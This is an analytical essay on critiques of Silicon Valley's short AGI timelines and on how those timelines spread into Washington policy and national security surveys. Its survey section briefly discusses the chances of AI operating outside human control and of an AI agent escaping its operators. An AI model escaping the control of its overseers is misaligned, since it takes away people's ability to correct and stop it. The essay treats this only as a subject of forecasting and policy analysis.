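Many critics of the San Francisco view argue that outsiders should already discount it because of how people in the city came to believe in short timelines, without waiting until 2027 or 2030 to see whose forecasts come true. Others accept that insiders may be right about AGI but think those insiders are neglecting more important things.

### What debunking can and cannot do

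A debunking argument explains why people believe something without assuming that it is true. If a man is sure his lottery ticket will win because a fortune-teller told him so, his confidence isn't evidence that it will, but it doesn't make the ticket any less likely to win either.

Suppose an outsider looks at the public evidence and gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. She then learns that most insiders expect it by then, which she thinks is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. Her estimate should rise to 56%. If a critic later persuades her that the insiders' friends and salaries would have led them to the same belief either way, her estimate should return to 30%. To go lower, she would need evidence about AI itself, such as a sign that progress was slowing.

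Some critics trace the belief in short timelines to science fiction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi write that today's debates about AI grew out of 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's stories and essays about the singularity. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the discussion. But Leo Szilard got the idea of the atomic bomb partly from fiction, and the bomb worked. He had read H.G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

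Debunking matters most where outsiders have only the insiders' word. Anyone can check a published proof without caring who wrote it or why. But an outsider who relies on Anthropic employees' feeling that they work twelve times as fast has much more reason to ask what besides a real speedup might have caused that feeling.

### Who stays to argue

People who find the case for short timelines convincing have a reason to move to the Bay Area, work on AI and write about it, while those who don't usually go back to their own work. Suppose 100 thoughtful people study the case and it convinces 20 of them. Half of those 20 write about it, but only two of the other 80 publish a rebuttal. A newcomer then finds ten authors in favour and two against, although 80 of the 100 people who studied the case found it unconvincing.

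The believers also get more practice at arguing. A neuroscientist may doubt that larger networks can produce human abilities, while a civil servant expects regulators to slow everything down. Each loses the argument to someone who has answered that objection many times. Nobody spends years collecting and improving the objections, as the believers have done with their own case. Defenders of a religion often have a similar advantage over casual doubters, who may never have heard the standard replies.

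Some critics add that people tend to become more worried about AI after moving to the Bay Area. They find this suspicious, because leaving familiar surroundings can make people more receptive to any idea, true or false. But newcomers could also become more worried because they see more of the evidence.

The best reply is that this imbalance would exist even if the believers were right. Few people in 1939 made a career of doubting the atomic bomb. A lopsided debate is therefore a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on who chose to speak. LEAP provides some, because most of its panelists would probably never have written an essay about AGI. Its experts' median date was much later than that of the guests at the Summit on Existential Security. This is what we would expect if the selection argument were right, though different definitions explain part of the gap.

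Events in 2026 weakened the argument somewhat. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding came from measurements, and the team that made them had not expected much acceleration. The result does not depend on how many sceptics lost interest and left. But people who take AGI seriously still make many of the decisions about what to measure.

There is also a real shortage of good sceptical writing. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues against expecting recursive self-improvement to produce a sudden leap. He has a strong forecasting record, having predicted the rapid fall in the cost of solar power and batteries. Yet he rarely blogs, and he wrote the essay only because Noah Smith talked him into it after a long private debate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*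 that too few people take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles to using it. They are starting a non-profit research organisation, STABL, to work on both, which should give some sceptics a reason to keep arguing.

### Software and everything else

Critics also often say that insiders know software well but understand other work poorly, so they expect AI to change other jobs as quickly as it changed programming. One of LEAP's experts, quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, said that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it."

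Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists is the critics' favourite example. He was an expert on neural networks, but the question was mostly about hospitals. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a blog post, argues that he went wrong because he did not know what radiologists do. They do much more than interpret images, so they would still have plenty of work even if a machine could read scans perfectly.

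The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). The essay distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed limits, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

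Kapoor and colleagues don't think these limits are permanent. They consider the claim that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic may answer that AI can find new drugs quickly but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they think the next question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

"Normal" is a confusing name for this view. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan said that AI was transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He therefore expects transformative AI by the usual definition, and disagrees with Dario Amodei mainly about how fast it will transform things. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, points out that he can even foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to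 AI, and questions whether that would be normal.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. Recent sales give some support to its argument about spread. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which means that many customers did not take decades to decide to buy AI. But buying it is only the start of adoption. A law firm can subscribe in an afternoon and then spend years changing how it trains junior lawyers.

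The more serious reply is that AI could speed up AI research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. Narayanan answers that programming already provides a test. In a September 2026 comment, he wrote that many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code. People had expected this to make software engineers obsolete, but the engineers are still there. Teams release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether its users are much better off. He expects the same in other office jobs, because people will still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

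He also listed steps that people tend to treat as one: handing tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Each can happen without the next, which is a useful warning against inferring superintelligence directly from Anthropic's share of AI-written code. But within weeks METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so automation had already led to faster progress, at least on test scores. Narayanan could reply that test scores are a poor measure, since he thinks true progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

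Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have shifted their position a little. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. In Seoul, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. He still thought nothing a company achieved in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were planning regular tests to give early warning of self-improvement.

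Their first results favour the sceptics. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Epoch AI likewise found that no model met its standards on real work. Events in 2026 weakened this criticism as it applies to AI research, where insiders know the job and the pace did pick up. They did little to weaken it as it applies to the rest of the economy, where Jason Furman still found only weak signs of higher productivity.

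### Faith and sales talk

Several critics think the belief in AGI is a kind of religion. Bucar (2026), a scholar of religion, argues in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* that technology leaders' "eschatology" is shaping how they develop AI. In her field, the word means a person's beliefs about where history is heading and what those beliefs require people to do now. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* describes a new religion among powerful people in Silicon Valley, who see humanity as a transitional species whose time is almost up.

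The best-known version of this charge comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they say inspired the race to build AGI. The term has spread well beyond the academic left. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, written for a Catholic magazine, Sammons (2026) calls the movement an "ape of Catholicism". Some insiders also see a resemblance to religion. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted in Christianity Today, sometimes suspects that much of the enthusiasm for AGI comes from "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture".

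Religious language makes it easy to exaggerate what believers expect. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes AGI as a class of sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings, but most of the disputed forecasts concern something much more modest, such as software that can do an accountant's job. She argues more persuasively that politicians and journalists now treat it as settled fact that AI will change everything and people can only adapt, while ignoring the stranger beliefs behind that conclusion.

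The best reply is that resembling a religion doesn't make a prediction false. Warnings about nuclear war also describe the end of the world and how people should act to prevent it. The resemblance means even less under Bucar's own definition, because she writes in TIME that everyone has an eschatology. Her examples include Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist who thinks people can build a better future with free childcare and buses, and Stephen Miller, an architect of the American immigration crackdown, who thinks people can win back a lost one. If everyone has such beliefs, having them can't show who is wrong. They do help explain why two people who both expect AGI in 2030 may react differently, one by joining OpenAI and the other by protesting outside it.

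Other critics stress money and power. The AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's social effects, argues that the promise of AGI sustains investment and gives AI priority over every other goal. For example, if AGI will soon solve climate change, there is no need to limit how much electricity data centres use today. The institute says Eric Schmidt has made roughly this argument. It also thinks warnings of extinction help AI companies by making their flawed products sound all-powerful.

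The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna look for similar motives in what executives write. In *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they go through recent statements by Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg about superhuman AI. The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a more general argument in *Beware the AI Prophets*, an episode of The Maybe's podcast Computer Says Maybe. She says that an executive who predicts that AI will be doing people's jobs next year is really giving a command. The prediction will come true if enough employers believe it and obey by buying the product and reorganising their companies.

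Véliz's argument works well for forecasts of layoffs and investment, which people can bring about by expecting them, but poorly for technical forecasts, because belief can't make an invalid proof valid. Even where the argument works, it explains how a forecast might come true, so it gives outsiders no reason to expect a later date.

The religious and commercial explanations also conflict, because a person who sincerely expects the end of the world is not making it up for investors. The events of September 2026 made it much harder to believe that AI researchers were only pretending. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes Coxon at length. According to him, many executives and senior researchers express their fears in private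 but tone them down for the press. Solnit reports that some people still suspected a publicity stunt.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues backed him while keeping their jobs. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Gilman agrees with another critic that the number seems to have no basis, and sincerity does not answer that criticism. Nor does it rebut the AI Now Institute's argument, because a sincere prophecy can attract money just as well as a cynical one.

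Some of the technical claims behind the ideological critique now look weak. In 2025 the AI Now Institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That may still be right, but a researcher who believes it could also expect someone to find a better approach next year, so it doesn't imply a particular timeline. The institute also relied on scholars who argue that AI can't create, only reflect or remix what people have already made. In 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is remixing only in a sense that would also cover the work of many human mathematicians.

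### China and the technology that already exists

Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu made a different complaint in a New York Times article in August 2025. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was alienating the public and distracting Americans from useful things they could do with existing AI. They accepted that AGI might come but said nobody knew when, and they argued that China cared more about putting AI to use than about surpassing human intelligence.

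Their argument has some historical support. *AI as Normal Technology* draws on a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the balance of power between countries depends more on how a new technology spreads through their economies than on who invents it first. On this view, a country with slightly worse models in every factory could overtake one with the best models in a few laboratories.

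The reply is that this conclusion depends on the date in dispute. If AGI is twenty years away, factories and schools that learn to use today's AI will have plenty of time to benefit. But if AI can automate AI research by 2028, a lead of a few months at that point might matter more than how many factories use today's AI well. Schmidt and Xu's argument is therefore most persuasive to readers who already doubt short timelines, and it gives believers little reason to change their dates.

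The criticism also exaggerates the choice between building better models and applying existing ones. American companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from products that people use now, and they spend much of it on the next model. Chinese developers have kept within months of the American frontier, so they are clearly working on better models too. Even so, nothing in 2026 refuted the basic worry that a country can lead in AI without benefiting much from it. By then the United States had the best models but very little measurable gain in productivity.

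### Critics have bubbles too

Sceptics of AI also read, interview and recommend one another. The writer Adam Becker and the computer scientist Cal Newport discussed where claims of AI doom come from and how to "shift the narrative" in *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (September 2026), an episode of Becker's podcast Dreaming Against The Machine. In their essay, Farrell and Shalizi cite Becker when they explain why science-fiction ideas still influence Silicon Valley. The show notes for Véliz's episode of Computer Says Maybe recommend an earlier episode with Becker, whose title includes "AGI is Scientifically Impossible". A reader may mistake the two podcasts and the essay for three independent sources, although Becker hosts one podcast, has been a guest on the other and is cited in the essay.

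Critics of Silicon Valley can also be too quick to accept numbers that support their distrust. Gizmodo reported that experts gave the technology leaders' timeline only a 23% chance of coming true, a misreading of LEAP's results that the Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected.

Critics are probably subject to a selection effect too. Someone who found a chatbot useless in 2023 may have stopped using chatbots and never seen what the models of 2026 can do. Critics also have books and podcasts to sell, though far less money depends on their being right.

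The two sides read each other's work, but not always kindly. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker thought live debates were a poor way to find the truth, so he published his arguments in an open letter instead. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" before turning to those arguments. In November Pinker (2026) published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Each man knows the other's views, but if C. Thi Nguyen is right that people leave an echo chamber by learning to trust someone outside it, an exchange like this one is unlikely to help anyone leave.

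In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call Daniel Kokotajlo's technical predictions from 2021 "eerily accurate". They add that his predictions about AI's social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he graciously conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. Each side gave the other credit for what it had got right, which is rare in this dispute.

### Right about the direction

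The philosopher Dan Williams took a similar position in November 2026. He divides insiders' beliefs into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Williams thinks insiders are right about the direction of these changes but overestimate their speed and scale. He expects AI self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation to be more gradual than insiders do.

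He calls his view "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic starts from the principle that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the largest and fastest change in history needs extraordinary evidence. She does not dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete, announce, as Gary Marcus once did, that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce.

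That principle leaves more room for the insiders to be right than it may seem to. Suppose a sceptic first gives a transformation of that size a 1% chance of starting within a few years, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the change is coming as if it isn't. She should now put the chance at about 17%. She would still bet against it, but few governments would ignore a 17% chance of the biggest upheaval in history. Williams reaches a similar conclusion. He knows of no decisive argument against the insiders, so he thinks that sceptics must allow that the insiders could be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

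However, insiders could be right about the direction and still be wrong about their timelines. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 agree about the direction. So do most of LEAP's economists, who expect AI to matter about as much as electricity. Insiders stand out because of the speed they expect, and Williams thinks they are probably wrong about the speed.

The difference matters most to individuals. A government that prepares for AGI in 2030 will waste little if it comes in 2045, because much of the preparation will still be useful, but a student who abandons her training in 2026 because she expects her skills to be worthless by 2030 could lose a great deal. In Seoul, Narayanan warned that people who rush to build wealth before AI replaces them may be missing the best years in history to learn to work with it.

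## How short timelines reached Washington

Belief in short AI timelines, which people once joked existed only in San Francisco, has evidently spread beyond the city. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of American national security practitioners gave a median date of 2032 for AGI. That was a year earlier than the date guests at the Summit on Existential Security had given in February, even though most of the practitioners had worked in government, some for decades.

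Participants have described some of the steps by which short timelines reached Washington, and public documents show others. The rest are guesses based on timing, funding or shared wording.

| Date | Possible link | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Research on scaling convinced future White House advisers, who then pushed for limits on chip sales to China | Documented by one of the advisers |
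| 2023 | A funder worried about advanced AI paid for fellows in Congress and federal agencies | Payments documented; any effect on officials' timelines inferred |
| 2023 | The same funder gave money to RAND, which helped to draft President Biden's order on AI | Gifts documented; RAND's role documented at second hand; any connection inferred |
| October 2024 | The advisers' view of AI shaped a national security memorandum | Documented by the same adviser |
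| November 2024 | "Situational Awareness" inspired a commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI | Inferred |
| May 2025 | Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* | Documented; any effect on policy inferred |
| August 2026 | AI break-ins and a letter from AI company staff moved members of Congress | Documented for one congressman |

### Scaling research in the White House

Washington took AI seriously before many people there talked about AGI. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Eric Schmidt as its chair and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google among its members. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. The commission's main concern was China, and its argument did not depend on AGI arriving by any particular year. Schmidt then founded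 the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue the work, and four years later he named the San Francisco Consensus there. The commission is good evidence that technology executives had Washington's attention, but it did not introduce short timelines to Washington.

The first people known to have brought a belief in scaling to the White House got much of it from a published paper. Ben Buchanan, an academic who studied hacking by governments, became one of President Biden's AI advisers. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he recalls that the 2020 scaling-laws paper by Dario Amodei and others gave mathematical support to what had been a few people's intuition. GPT-3 followed a few months later and showed that large investments could produce much more capable machines. That summer, Buchanan argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should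 worry less about data and more about computing power.

He joined the White House in 2021 along with several people who agreed with him, including Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. They spent two years arguing for restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, while most senior officials were busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The restrictions took effect in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

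The paper is a better source for a belief than gossip at parties, since anyone could read it, though many people in government did not. But Buchanan says he already held these hypotheses when he arrived at the White House, so at this stage the belief reached the government mainly because the government hired people who held it.

### Money for fellows and think tanks

Congress has few staff who know much about AI, and a 1970 law lets non-profit organisations pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was using this arrangement to support more than a dozen AI fellows, some of them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises Politico's findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three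 senators for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

Some critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would draw attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would immediately restrict technology companies. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon replied that its programme does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology.

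A screening test would hardly be necessary, though, because people who apply for a fellowship in AI policy probably already think AI is important. And a fellow who explains the subject to a busy senator may affect that senator's opinions more than a lobbyist would. But nobody has published the fellows' timelines, or compared senators who had a fellow with those who did not. People can also worry about the long-term risks of AI without believing that AGI is near. The fellows also had well-funded competition. Lazzaro notes that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

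Open Philanthropy also gave money to RAND, a think tank that has advised the American military since the 1940s. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, the first grant was $5.5 million in April 2023, for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a second grant, of $10.5 million, that October. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both. He had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and served on Schmidt's commission, and at one point he sat on Horizon's advisory board.

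Biden signed a long executive order on AI at the end of that October. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports, citing Politico, that RAND had a critical part in drafting it and that it contained extensive reporting requirements for AI developers. The order singled out models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, as someone who believed in scaling would. But the gifts do not show that Open Philanthropy bought this provision. RAND takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly from government. Matheny had also been interested in the subject long before 2023, so Open Philanthropy may have funded someone who already agreed with it.

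### What Buchanan told Ezra Klein

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. In it, the White House (2024) described a paradigm shift in the field, "one that has occurred mostly outside of Government." CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes another passage, which says the government must "urgently consider" how large language models and other increasingly general systems could transform national security. Buchanan helped write the memorandum. It reads as if the people who wrote it expected progress to continue, but it does not predict a year for AGI.

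Buchanan came closer to giving one after he left office, in a March 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein for a podcast episode called "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". He defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that he thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, and that he had been urging journalists and policymakers to take the possibility seriously. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)* gives a slightly earlier date, during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

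The episode's title was stronger than the evidence in it. Buchanan was one former adviser, and he had arrived with strong views about AI. Klein gave the most definite timeline, two to three years, and said people in AI companies and government kept telling him AGI was close. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, complained that the two men planned policy around an early date without discussing the case against it, such as the disappointing reviews of GPT-4.5. He put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero.

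Marcus did give Buchanan credit for calling for "intellectual humility". In the same answer, Buchanan had said that a person could reasonably extend the trend lines and conclude that the technology was "coming pretty soon", even with no detailed plan for 2027. Klein later told Marcus by email that Buchanan probably meant humility about what the government should do, not about the date, which is the more natural reading.

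They disagreed more seriously about the chip restrictions. Marcus thought such policies rested almost entirely on the assumption that AGI was near and that language models would lead to it. If he was right, the restrictions would be strong evidence that the White House expected AGI soon. But Buchanan told ChinaTalk that they made sense without any assumption about AGI, because the same chips can help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. The administration gave those reasons at the time. It may also have had private ones, and Buchanan's enthusiasm for computing power clearly came from AI. Even so, some of the officials who approved the restrictions had probably never thought about AGI.

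Buchanan disclosed in the later interview that he now advises Anthropic and other companies. He is therefore no longer an independent source on whether the companies are right. But this work doesn't explain how he formed his view of scaling, which dates from 2020, before Anthropic existed.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

A month after Biden's memorandum, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a much bolder step, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of nearly all others in a supplier's queue.

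Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted in "Situational Awareness" that the American government would be running its own AGI project by 2028, and had compared it to the Manhattan Project. The commissioners may have got the idea from him, but the main evidence is the shared comparison, and many people had already compared AI to the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner's ideas may also have reached the president through his daughter Ivanka Trump, who had recommended the essays online. A commenter under the forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* guessed that her recommendation mattered more than the commission did, because Trump values personal loyalty.

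The commission's annual report gave readers little help in judging how near AGI was. It ran to nearly 800 pages but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, all in connection with the recommendation. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report contained no evidence of such a race. In one sentence, it defined AGI in two incompatible ways, as AI that is at least as good as people and as AI that beats the sharpest human minds at everything, milestones that could be years apart. Of all the steps by which short timelines reached Washington, this one looks most like officials picking up an idea without the evidence for it.

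Schmidt was among those who opposed the proposal. In March 2025, Schmidt published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). They argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would work only if rivals did not interfere, and that China would more likely sabotage it, since losing the race could leave China permanently weaker. They expected every country that sought sole control of superintelligence to face the same threat, and called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

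Their plan also called for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other hostile groups, and for staying competitive in chips and other technology. They did not question short timelines, since a threat of sabotage only makes sense if both governments think superintelligence is close enough to be worth sabotaging. The same month, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" and would win the AI race. He was promoting American AI in general, so his remark is better evidence that the comparison was popular than of his own timeline.

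### Vance, Sacks and the reversal of 2026

Vice President Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, the most famous forecast in the field, which had been published weeks earlier. Douthat had recently interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about it. Vance discussed whether the United States could ever pause AI development, and worried that China would carry on if it did. But he was fairly relaxed about AI taking people's jobs, which happens fast in the scenario, so he evidently had not accepted all of it.

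Three months later David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, dismissed one of its central ideas. He wrote that the "doomer" predictions, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence, had been wrong. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar abilities and the companies kept overtaking one another. His description of the market in August 2025 was accurate. But he was arguing against a sudden takeoff, and someone could accept his argument and still expect AGI by 2030. Marcus had guessed in March that Sacks believed AGI was imminent, which shows the risk of inferring an official's beliefs from the official's friends.

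Sacks's views are also hard to explain if San Francisco's opinions spread through contact. He had spent most of his career there as an entrepreneur and investor, and few people in government knew the AI industry better.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the Pentagon declared in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." "Alignment" was once a specialist term among people who feared losing control of AI, and the Pentagon used it to say that it was less worried than they were.

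By the summer the administration had begun intervening in model releases. In June Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not require licences. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Another presidential document that June told the Pentagon to get frontier models to soldiers and analysts faster, so the government had not simply become cautious.

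On 29 September AI companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), an order signed the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" whenever they meant AI, without changing the legal definition. Used that way, the term covers even spam filters, so the accord's name is almost no evidence that the president shares the San Francisco view of when machines will surpass people.

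The AI Now Institute sees more continuity than change. In 2025 it argued that the government had acted as "chief enabler" of the companies' race to AGI under both Biden and Trump, and cited Klein's interview as evidence. That description fits the years of investment and deregulation better than it fits a government that makes a company withdraw its best products. A president who wants American companies to beat Chinese ones also has reason to help them even if AGI is decades away.

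### The survey of 111 practitioners

Surveys help because official acts are a poor guide to officials' timelines. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, sending 350 invitations and getting 111 completed responses. The respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former White House staff. Of all respondents, 87% had worked for the government or still did, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of those with government experience had served in the Defense Department, about a third in the State Department and a third in the White House or its offices.

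National security practitioners and policymakers are hard to reach. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, says in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) that her organisation had struggled to reach them in the past.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Year of AGI, best guess | Median 2032; 80% said 2035 or earlier |
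| Year by which AGI is 90% likely | Median 2040 |
| Year of superintelligence, best guess | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| Will there be reliable warning signs before AGI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
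| Biggest threats from AI (top three) | 72% included misuse by adversaries, 39% included people gradually ceding control |

The practitioners share San Francisco's timelines more than its fears about AI. Most put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next 50 years below 1%, while Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it above 10% for this decade alone. The practitioners worried mainly about what America's enemies would do with AI. Most gave single-digit chances of a catastrophe, so they can't have thought of losing control as the end of the world. Some may have pictured loss of control as an AI agent escaping its operators for a week and doing limited damage.

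The typical respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would escape human control within ten years, and so thought it would probably not happen. Even the Institute for Security and Technology has misdescribed this result. According to Mauro, its lead author said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control in that time. The institute's summary of *AI and the Future of National Security* says that 33% of them expected it.

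The most quoted result, the institute's announcement that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable, has a similar problem. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, and they chose from ranges of probability. About 25 of them (45%) chose a higher range for the actual risk than for the acceptable one. Another 16% chose the same range for both, so their estimates could have been slightly above or below their limits.

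### How much the date of 2032 can bear

The survey defined AGI as AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains" but did not specify which humans. A respondent who pictured an average person might give a date several years earlier than one who pictured a leading surgeon or physicist. The LEAP and Summit surveys set further conditions. AI that met this survey's definition could still fail LEAP's test because it was too expensive, or the Summit's because it could not do manual work.

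The practitioners' definition is closest to Buchanan's. Different definitions therefore explain part of the 18-year gap between the practitioners and LEAP's experts, who said 2050. They probably don't explain all of it, since the Summit's guests were given a demanding definition and still said 2033.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the practitioners' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite the AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote *AI 2027* and are about as much a part of the San Francisco circle as forecasters can be, and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than human-level ability in everything. LEAP would have been the obvious third comparison, especially since the Forecasting Research Institute runs it and two of the institute's staff helped to write the report. Including it would have made the agreement look much weaker.

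The larger uncertainty is about who answered. The institute invited people through its professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. More than half of the respondents named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. An arms control negotiator who thought AI was overrated had little reason to spend 40 minutes on a project called the AI Risk Barometer, even for the $150 fee.

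About 70 of the 111 respondents expected AGI by 2032, but another 239 people were invited and did not answer. The share of all invitees who held that view could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 239 shared it, to 88%, if all of them did. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but the survey doesn't show where. The invitation list was also not a random sample of Washington, and the institute warns that its sample probably contains too many people who already consider AI important.

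The Future of Life Institute paid for the work. It campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so it would welcome evidence that officials are worried. The Institute for Security and Technology says it alone is responsible for the findings, and nothing suggests that anyone altered an answer. A funder is more likely to influence the choice of survey questions and which results come first in the press release.

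The survey had smaller faults too. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, and 16 people answered in an interview, where it is harder to admit to an unfashionable opinion. Seventeen people, about 15% of the group, gave dates that contradicted one another, such as an earlier year for a 90% chance of AGI than for a 50% chance. The researchers kept those people's middle dates. With that many contradictory answers, some of the other respondents probably hadn't thought very hard about their forecasts either.

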